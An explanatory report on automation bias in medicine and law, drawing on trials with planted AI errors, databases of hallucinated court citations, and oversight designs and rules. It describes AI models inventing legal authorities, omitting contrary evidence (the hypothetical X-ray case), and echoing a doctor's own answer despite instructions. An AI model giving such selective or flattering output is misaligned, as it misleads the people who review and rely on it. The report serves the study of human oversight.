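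### One patient, two reviews

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested clinicians on patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes can occur together and need different treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A hypothetical patient with this condition illustrates how a review can fail.

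A 74-year-old woman with a history of heart failure arrives breathless, with swollen legs, a fever and a cough. Her chest X-ray shows a shadow in one lung. She has pneumonia and her heart failure has worsened, so she needs both antibiotics and diuretics. The AI diagnoses only heart failure. It supports this diagnosis with her history, her swollen legs and a guideline on heart failure. Everything in its explanation is true, but it leaves out the fever and the shadow.

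In the failed review, a doctor with eight patients waiting opens the AI's answer first. The guideline passage it cites does describe heart failure, so the doctor takes it as support for that diagnosis, orders diuretics and moves on. The doctor could have recognised pneumonia and had the authority to prescribe antibiotics, but had little time and looked only at the evidence the AI supplied.

In the review that works, the doctor examines the patient and writes down "pneumonia, perhaps heart failure too" before opening the AI's answer, which makes the disagreement about pneumonia obvious. The doctor sees that the guideline passage doesn't rule out pneumonia, and asks a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer to look at the shadow. The patient gets both treatments. The AI's answer still helped by strengthening the case for heart failure, which the doctor had only suspected.

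### What wrong advice does to professionals

The trial closest to this situation took place in Pakistan in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training, each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors.

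Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 clinicians likelihood scores for each of the three causes of respiratory failure, with no written explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography study in which 27 radiologists rated images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Study | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
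|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan | 84.9% (error-free advice) | 73.3% (half the advice wrong) |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 62% (no AI) | 50% |
| Mammography, inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammography, very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The adjusted difference of 14.0 points in Pakistan understates the effect of wrong advice, because only half of the advice was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

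The result from Jabbour and colleagues is less clean, because every clinician did the unaided cases first. Tiredness could explain part of the drop.

One large trial provides only weak evidence that doctors can resist wrong AI advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whereas lay people on an easier task lost up to 21 percentage points. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong suggestions to change.

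These experiments measure how easily wrong advice sways people, but not how much harm it does in practice, where wrong advice may be much rarer. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about one in 44. With the AI's help, pathologists corrected their own wrong diagnosis in 477 readings.

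It is also unclear how much fluent prose adds to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people defer more, but found no study that tested this directly. The radiologists deferred heavily to a category alone, without any prose.

### Invented authorities in court

People miss errors even when they could easily check for them. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, yet lawyers keep citing cases that don't exist. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had made up. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), they then tried to conceal where the citations came from, and the judge sanctioned them for bad faith.

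The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. These counts don't measure how often lawyers' AI tools make errors, because they include only errors that somebody caught, and both the use of AI and the scrutiny of filings have grown.

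In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support, which is harder to catch than an invented case. According to Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case from November 2025, a lawyer did both, citing one invented case and misrepresenting four others. The tribunal referred the lawyer for professional discipline.

Many of the people responsible for checking a model's output lack the tools or knowledge to do it. A later version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts 803 people without a lawyer, 509 lawyers and 16 judges among those involved in 1,345 incidents up to April 2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people who represent themselves have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

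People need to check answers even from specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking professionals to decide before they see the AI's suggestion protects their independence, but trials have not shown that it improves their final decisions. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the suggestion either before or after making their own diagnosis, and final accuracy was about the same either way.

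However, when the AI gave its suggestion first and a language model explained it, the share of "deferential" physicians was 19 percentage points higher. These physicians got cases right only when the AI was right. The same would be true of physicians who didn't know the answers, so the figure may overstate blind trust.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports another randomised trial, in which 70 physicians worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

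The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is unsurprising, because the AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%) and following it was usually wise. The trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

In the trial, physicians who reached their own answers before consulting the model pasted those answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physicians' answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern, that a model may repeat a doctor's own idea and seem to confirm it independently. A doctor who wants a second opinion should give the model only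 the facts of the case.

The Yale study mentioned earlier, in which AI-written clinical notes often left out details, also had people write their own note before seeing the AI's. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), first-year medical students wrote a note after examining an actor playing a patient. Of the 104 students, 47 volunteered to revise their note after reading one that an AI had produced from a recording. Fourth-year students then scored the original and revised notes without knowing which was which.

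The students' revised notes were about as good as their originals, except in the section on the patient's main complaint, where the average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100 (p = 0.05). The AI notes were also weakest in that section, where only 8 of the 47 gave the duration of the symptoms. More than half of the students agreed that the AI note left out important details, yet some of their own notes got worse in that section.

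Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected the students from greater harm. The study can't confirm this, because it had no group that started from the AI's draft, and the students chose whether to take part. Nine of the 12 weakest notes improved and eight of the 12 strongest got worse, but scores at the extremes tend to move towards the average on a second measurement anyway.

### Checking sources and adding warnings

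Checking sources helps only if the reader can tell a passage that proves the answer from one that merely covers the same topic. In a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The risk appears when the cases are split by what the physicians thought of the citations:

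| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomize the citations. A physician who was already unsure may have been quicker both to see support in a passage and to change the answer. Even so, as well as reading the sources, staff should ask whether the passage would look any different if the answer were wrong.

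A randomised trial gives some support for using warnings from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light could work less well on a model's own mistakes, because the errors in the trial were planted.

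### Second readers

A second reader can find errors that the first has accepted. NYU Langone Health tried AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than summaries written by physicians, but the senior doctors who read them afterwards found more errors in the AI's, so the lighter editing didn't mean the drafts were better.

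Light editing is common in ordinary practice too. Taylor (2026) found that doctors left 143 of 960 AI-written notes unedited. That was probably harmless in most cases, since 94.7% of the 356 notes assessed for errors had no significant ones. But a few errors could have caused serious harm, and a hospital can't know in advance which notes contain them. It could send a second reader a random sample of notes, along with every note that affects a high-risk treatment. The second reader should look at the original record before the draft, or both readers may make the same mistake.

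### Letting the model abstain

In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were probably wrong. Withholding these predictions helped clinicians only partly.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
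| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding a wrong prediction prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had confirmed they understood that it wasn't. Those who had used decision-support tools before did about as well as with no AI.

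This was also an unusually favourable test of abstention. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong, but the researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones.

Demir's legal experiment shows how hard it is for models to abstain only when they should. Models had to pick the holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) that matched a citation, or abstain by answering that none of the options did. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the right holding was missing. Six language models, mostly at their lowest reasoning setting, still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those cases. The most cautious model was Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of those cases, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had a right answer.

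Jev was more cautious than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six language models. It made about 130 fewer wrong picks when the right holding was missing, but it abstained unnecessarily at least 660 more times when the holding was there. A law firm using Jev would therefore do about five extra lookups for each wrong citation it avoided. That is probably worthwhile for a court filing, but Demir knows of no measured estimate of how much harm a wrong citation does.

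Requiring two models to agree may be more practical. When Demir accepted a language model's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, the number of wrong citations halved. A person has to review the cases where the models disagree.

### Limiting use, and what each design costs

Some tasks may be unsuitable for AI because nobody can check the result in time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, from bans on AI-generated filings to rules that lawyers must disclose its use. No trial has measured whether these orders reduce errors. Banning AI also means losing benefits such as the 12-point gain in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

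Few studies have timed the other safeguards either:

| Design | Cost in time |
|---|---|
| Decide first | About 57 seconds more per case than seeing the AI first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, or 92 seconds among those who followed the instructions |
| Check sources | Under two minutes per question, including answering it, for short passages with the relevant sentences highlighted; whole documents take longer |
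| Warnings from other models | A few seconds to read, plus three more model runs per case |
| Second reader | Up to a full second review of each selected case |
| Abstention | Unaided work on every withheld case, including those the model would have got right |
| Limits on use | All the time the AI would have saved |

Only the figures for deciding first were measured by timing people. The figure for sources comes from the planned length of the session, and the rest are estimates based on what each design involves.

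Reviewing a model's output can use up the time the model was meant to save, so a hospital that expects both careful review and large time savings may get neither. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that doctors may spend longer correcting AI-drafted messages than they would have spent writing their own. In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer.

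For a high-risk decision, the most defensible approach is for the professional to decide before seeing the model's answer, keep that decision out of the model's prompt, and send serious disagreements to a second person who has not seen the model's answer. Nobody has tested these steps together. They also can't catch an error that the professional and the model share, so a second person should also review a random sample of the cases where they agree.

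### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from this bias.

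Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or a general requirement for evidence from outside the system. The Act's nearest equivalent to a second-reader requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

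These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not lawyers' own research tools.

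In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, and it must advise health professionals, not patients. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. When only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the agency now generally doesn't intend to regulate software just for giving a single recommendation, provided it meets the other conditions.

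This exemption encourages developers to show reasoning and sources, which is useful but does not guarantee a sound review. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues could inspect the basis of each answer but still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis for an answer, not on how often such reviews catch errors.

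American lawyers already have a duty to check AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells them to understand the risks of generative AI and verify what it produces. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify in each filing that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Demir reports similar proposals in California and Texas.

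### Safeguard or scapegoat?

Critics argue that a "human in the loop" mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. With autonomous agents, according to Axios, it is no longer clear what the loop is or where people fit into it.

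The court cases partly support the critics. Judges punish the person who signed the filing, and *Who Checks the Citations?* describes these sanctions as reactive, uneven and unable to fix the underlying causes. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that false output is now a foreseeable risk, which weakens a lawyer's excuse of not knowing about it. By the same reasoning, the firm that bought the tool and the company that sold it could also have foreseen the errors.

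Another objection is that human review may make good answers worse. Medical Economics describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians on a subset of them. In the Everett and Chanda trials, physicians with AI help did no better than the AI alone. But in all these tests, the model received a case somebody had already written up. In the invented example, the AI's omission mattered because a doctor could still examine the patient and look at the X-ray.

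Human review also has measurable benefits. In Chanda's study, physicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. Automatic acceptance of the AI's answer would have kept none of those right answers, but the physicians still gave up about one in three.

Whether oversight works therefore depends on the workplace, and an organisation should test its own by measuring how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch under a normal workload. Where errors are rare, it helps to save the AI's past mistakes and mix them into the reviewers' training cases, where they can't affect a patient. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the organisation should give them more time or better evidence, or stop using the system for that task. Disciplining the person who signed off on an error would leave the next reviewer just as likely to miss it.
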